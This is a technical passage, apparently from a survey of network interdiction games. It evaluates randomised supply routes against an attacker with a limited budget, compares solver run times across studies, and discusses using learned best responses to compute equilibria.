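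The NP-hardness of the additive game with unequal costs has little effect in these tests because the budget is small. With whole-number costs and a budget of 6, the dynamic programming table for the knapsack problem has seven columns, or about 1.1 million entries on the largest map. A budget of 6,000 in finer units would make the table roughly 900 times as large, and the tests do not show how the algorithm would perform at that size.

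The experiments also don't compare the double oracle algorithm with any other way of computing the equilibrium, so it is unknown how much time the algorithm saves. For the largest map, the budget graph would have about 1.1 million nodes and up to 2.2 million arcs, which makes its linear program too large for a handheld device, but perhaps not for a server.

### Randomised routes against predictable ones

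To show what randomisation achieves, the tests convert the attacks into a chance of getting through. A vehicle survives a hit on a bridge with probability 0.5 and a hit on an ordinary road with probability 0.8, and the probabilities multiply. (The printed formula multiplies the probabilities of destruction instead, but the reported results match the survival probabilities.) With a budget of 6, the results are:

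| Trip | Fastest route | Fixed route chosen to limit bridge attacks | Randomised routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miramar to Carlsbad | 3.1% | 10% | 70% |
| Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad | 1.6% | no improvement possible | 29% |
| Kramatorsk to Niu-York | 8% | 20% | 71% |

The fastest route from Miramar crosses 15 bridges. The interdictor can hit five of them, which leaves a survival probability of 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. The fastest route on the longer trip from Twentynine Palms crosses 34 bridges, and the interdictor can hit six.

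These differences are large, but the comparison assumes that the interdictor knows the fixed route and concentrates every attack on it. A fixed route would do better against an opponent who had not discovered it. The table therefore shows how much a predictable planner loses once the opponent has learned the route, but not how much the equilibrium improves on simpler ways of randomizing, such as choosing with equal probability among a few routes that share no bridges.

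The road network limits how well the vehicle can avoid attacks by randomising its route. Near Twentynine Palms, all the useful routes pass through a few bottlenecks. With a budget of 1, the vehicle meets no attack in half of its trips, but with a budget of 2 it meets one bridge attack in 99% of them. With a budget of 4, it nearly always meets one bridge attack and two attacks on ordinary roads. In the denser network around Kramatorsk, the vehicle avoids every attack in 49% to 75% of trips, depending on the budget.

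### Plans made for the wrong budget

A planner rarely knows the interdictor's budget. The tests therefore compute a plan for each of the six budgets and measure the chance of getting through with that plan against interdictors with each budget. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is for the plan made for the interdictor's actual budget, and the bracketed range covers the other five plans.

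| True budget | Miramar | Twentynine Palms | Kramatorsk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% (83–86%) | 75% (64–75%) | 88% (88–90%) |
| 2 | 83% (50–79%) | 58% (46–54%) | 85% (80–83%) |
| 3 | 85% (55–79%) | 38% (31–50%) | 89% (74–78%) |
| 4 | 75% (45–77%) | 34% (25–35%) | 81% (63–76%) |
| 5 | 73% (35–73%) | 27% (19–28%) | 83% (51–79%) |
| 6 | 70% (38–72%) | 29% (16–26%) | 71% (42–80%) |

Underestimating the interdictor's budget can greatly reduce the chance of success. On the Miramar trip, the plan for a budget of 1 succeeds only 35% of the time against a budget of 5, less than half as often as the plan made for that budget. Overestimating can also lower the success rate. If the true budget is 3, the plan for a budget of 6 succeeds 57% of the time instead of 85%.

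In 7 of the 18 cases, however, some plan for a wrong budget does better than the plan for the right one. This is possible only because the table measures something other than what the plans optimise. The equilibrium plan guarantees the lowest expected sum of travel costs and penalties, to within the tolerance, but the table reports the chance of survival, which ignores travel costs and depends on a product.

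Suppose one plan meets exactly one bridge attack on every trip, and another meets two on half of its trips and none on the rest. Both have an expected penalty of 3, but the first succeeds with probability 0.5 and the second with probability (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. The additive payoff does not reflect this difference, although most commanders would care about it.

The penalties of 1 and 3 do fit the survival probabilities on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of 0.5 is about 3.1 times the logarithm of 0.8, so a trip's total penalty is almost proportional to the logarithm of the chance of survival. Minimising the expected penalty therefore roughly maximises the expected logarithm of this chance, rather than the chance itself. A planner who wants as many trucks as possible to arrive needs a payoff closer to the capture payoff, which has harder oracles.

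Comparing budgets is further complicated because the formula for interdiction costs includes the budget, so a larger budget also raises the cost of interdicting edges near the start and the end. This may help to explain why the Miramar plan for a budget of 3 succeeds 75% of the time against a budget of 2 but 85% against a budget of 3. If the costs stayed the same, an interdictor with the larger budget could always copy the strategy of one with the smaller budget.

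Small differences between plans in the table, such as 72% versus 70%, probably mean little, because the reported figures don't fully agree with one another. With a budget of 6 on the Miramar trip, the published attack frequencies are 14% for no attack and 86% for one bridge attack. These imply a 57% chance of getting through, but the reported figure is 70%. With a budget of 2 on the trip from Twentynine Palms, the frequencies imply about 50%, but the reported figure is 58%. The main result still holds, since even with the lower figure for Miramar, the randomised plan is about 18 times as successful as the fastest route.

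### Why the additive maps could be so large

The payoff changed between the 252-node experiment in 2011 and the 56,410-node experiment in 2025, and the capture solver from 2013 already handled a map about as large as the one for the Miramar trip. The increase in nodes therefore doesn't show steady progress on a single problem.

| Tests | Payoff | Largest road map | Tolerance | Run times on that map |
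|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUGGED, 2011 | Capture | 252 nodes | Exact | 17 s to 9.5 hours |
| SNARES, 2013 | Capture | 9,503 nodes | 0.001 | 13 s to 2 hours |
| Layered graphs, 2024 | Capture, moving patrol | 721 nodes, copied for each time step | 0.001 | Limit of 6 hours |
| Naval supply routing, 2025 | Additive | 56,410 nodes | 0.1 | 20 to 84 s |

Faster computers explain little of the recent difference. The layered-graph tests in 2024 and the supply-routing tests in 2025 both ran on Intel Xeon Gold 6226 processors with 32 GB of memory. Memory may have mattered more in the early years, since the 2011 tests of RUGGED used only 2 GB, and it still ran out of memory on some 200-node networks in 2013.

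The looser tolerance probably helped, but less than a comparison of the raw numbers would imply. A tolerance of 0.1 is a tenth of the penalty for one hit on an ordinary road, while in a capture game with a target worth 1, a tolerance of 0.001 is a tenth of a percentage point in the probability of escape. In the RUGGED test with 50 nodes, reaching the exact equilibrium took about 50% more rounds than reaching a gap of 1%. Even if a tighter tolerance required ten times as many rounds on the Twentynine Palms map, 1,400 rounds at 0.6 seconds each would take 14 minutes. The restricted games would become larger and slower to solve, but they are ordinary linear programs.

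That leaves the oracles as the most likely explanation. The additive oracles compute only a shortest path and a small knapsack table, while the exact capture oracles solve mixed-integer programs. Stopping these programs after one second made a clear difference on a map with only 87 nodes, so many of the exact calls must have taken longer than that. The supply-routing algorithm completes a whole round in 0.6 seconds on a map with more than 600 times as many nodes.

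SNARES also supports this explanation. It kept the capture payoff but replaced most exact oracle calls with quick heuristics, and its run times fell by a factor of hundreds. A proper test would run both payoff rules on the same maps, with the same budget and computer, and with a tolerance set to the same fraction of the payoff range. None of the studies above includes such a test.

Shared test problems would make such comparisons easier. In 2025, Krever, Černý and colleagues introduced GUARD, a benchmark that builds realistic matrix and security games for testing equilibrium algorithms.

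### Learned best responses

If even a heuristic search is too slow, a neural network can learn to respond instead. *Policy-space response oracles*, the family that includes McAleer and colleagues' anytime method, follow the steps of the double oracle algorithm but typically train each new strategy by reinforcement learning. In neural fictitious self-play, each player learns a response to the opponent's average past behaviour. Černý and colleagues list its application to network security games among methods that rarely guarantee the quality of the equilibrium, and they consider such methods less suitable for high-stakes security.

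Part of the problem is the neural network's input. In the five-layer example from the section on capture payoffs, a path player who knows only the current node can guarantee just half the value of the game, and more training cannot change that. Černý and colleagues conclude that the input to a learned strategy must include the player's route so far as well as the current node.

A learned strategy also needs a test that can reveal its weaknesses. An even split between the two faster of the three parallel roads costs 3.5 against a best response, but only 1.5 against a poorly trained interdictor that always hits the third road. A match against any particular opponent can only underestimate a strategy's worst-case cost, so a good result may mean that the opponent is weak.

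The equilibrium gap, which Zhuang and colleagues also use, avoids this problem if it is computed with exact oracles. It cannot be compared with a score from matches between trained players, even if both are in the same units.

Under the additive payoff, this check only requires estimating the edge probabilities of a learned route planner from a large sample of its routes and then solving a single knapsack problem, which takes a fraction of a second even on the Twentynine Palms map. The result is the most damage an interdictor could inflict on the sampled routes.

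Under the capture payoff, the exact check becomes harder as the path player uses more routes, and a neural network may give some probability to nearly every route. A practical solution is to draw a few hundred routes from the network and have the path player choose among them with equal probability. The interdictor's oracle can then find the best response to this list. Any resulting guarantee applies only to the list, so the path player has to use the list instead of the network.
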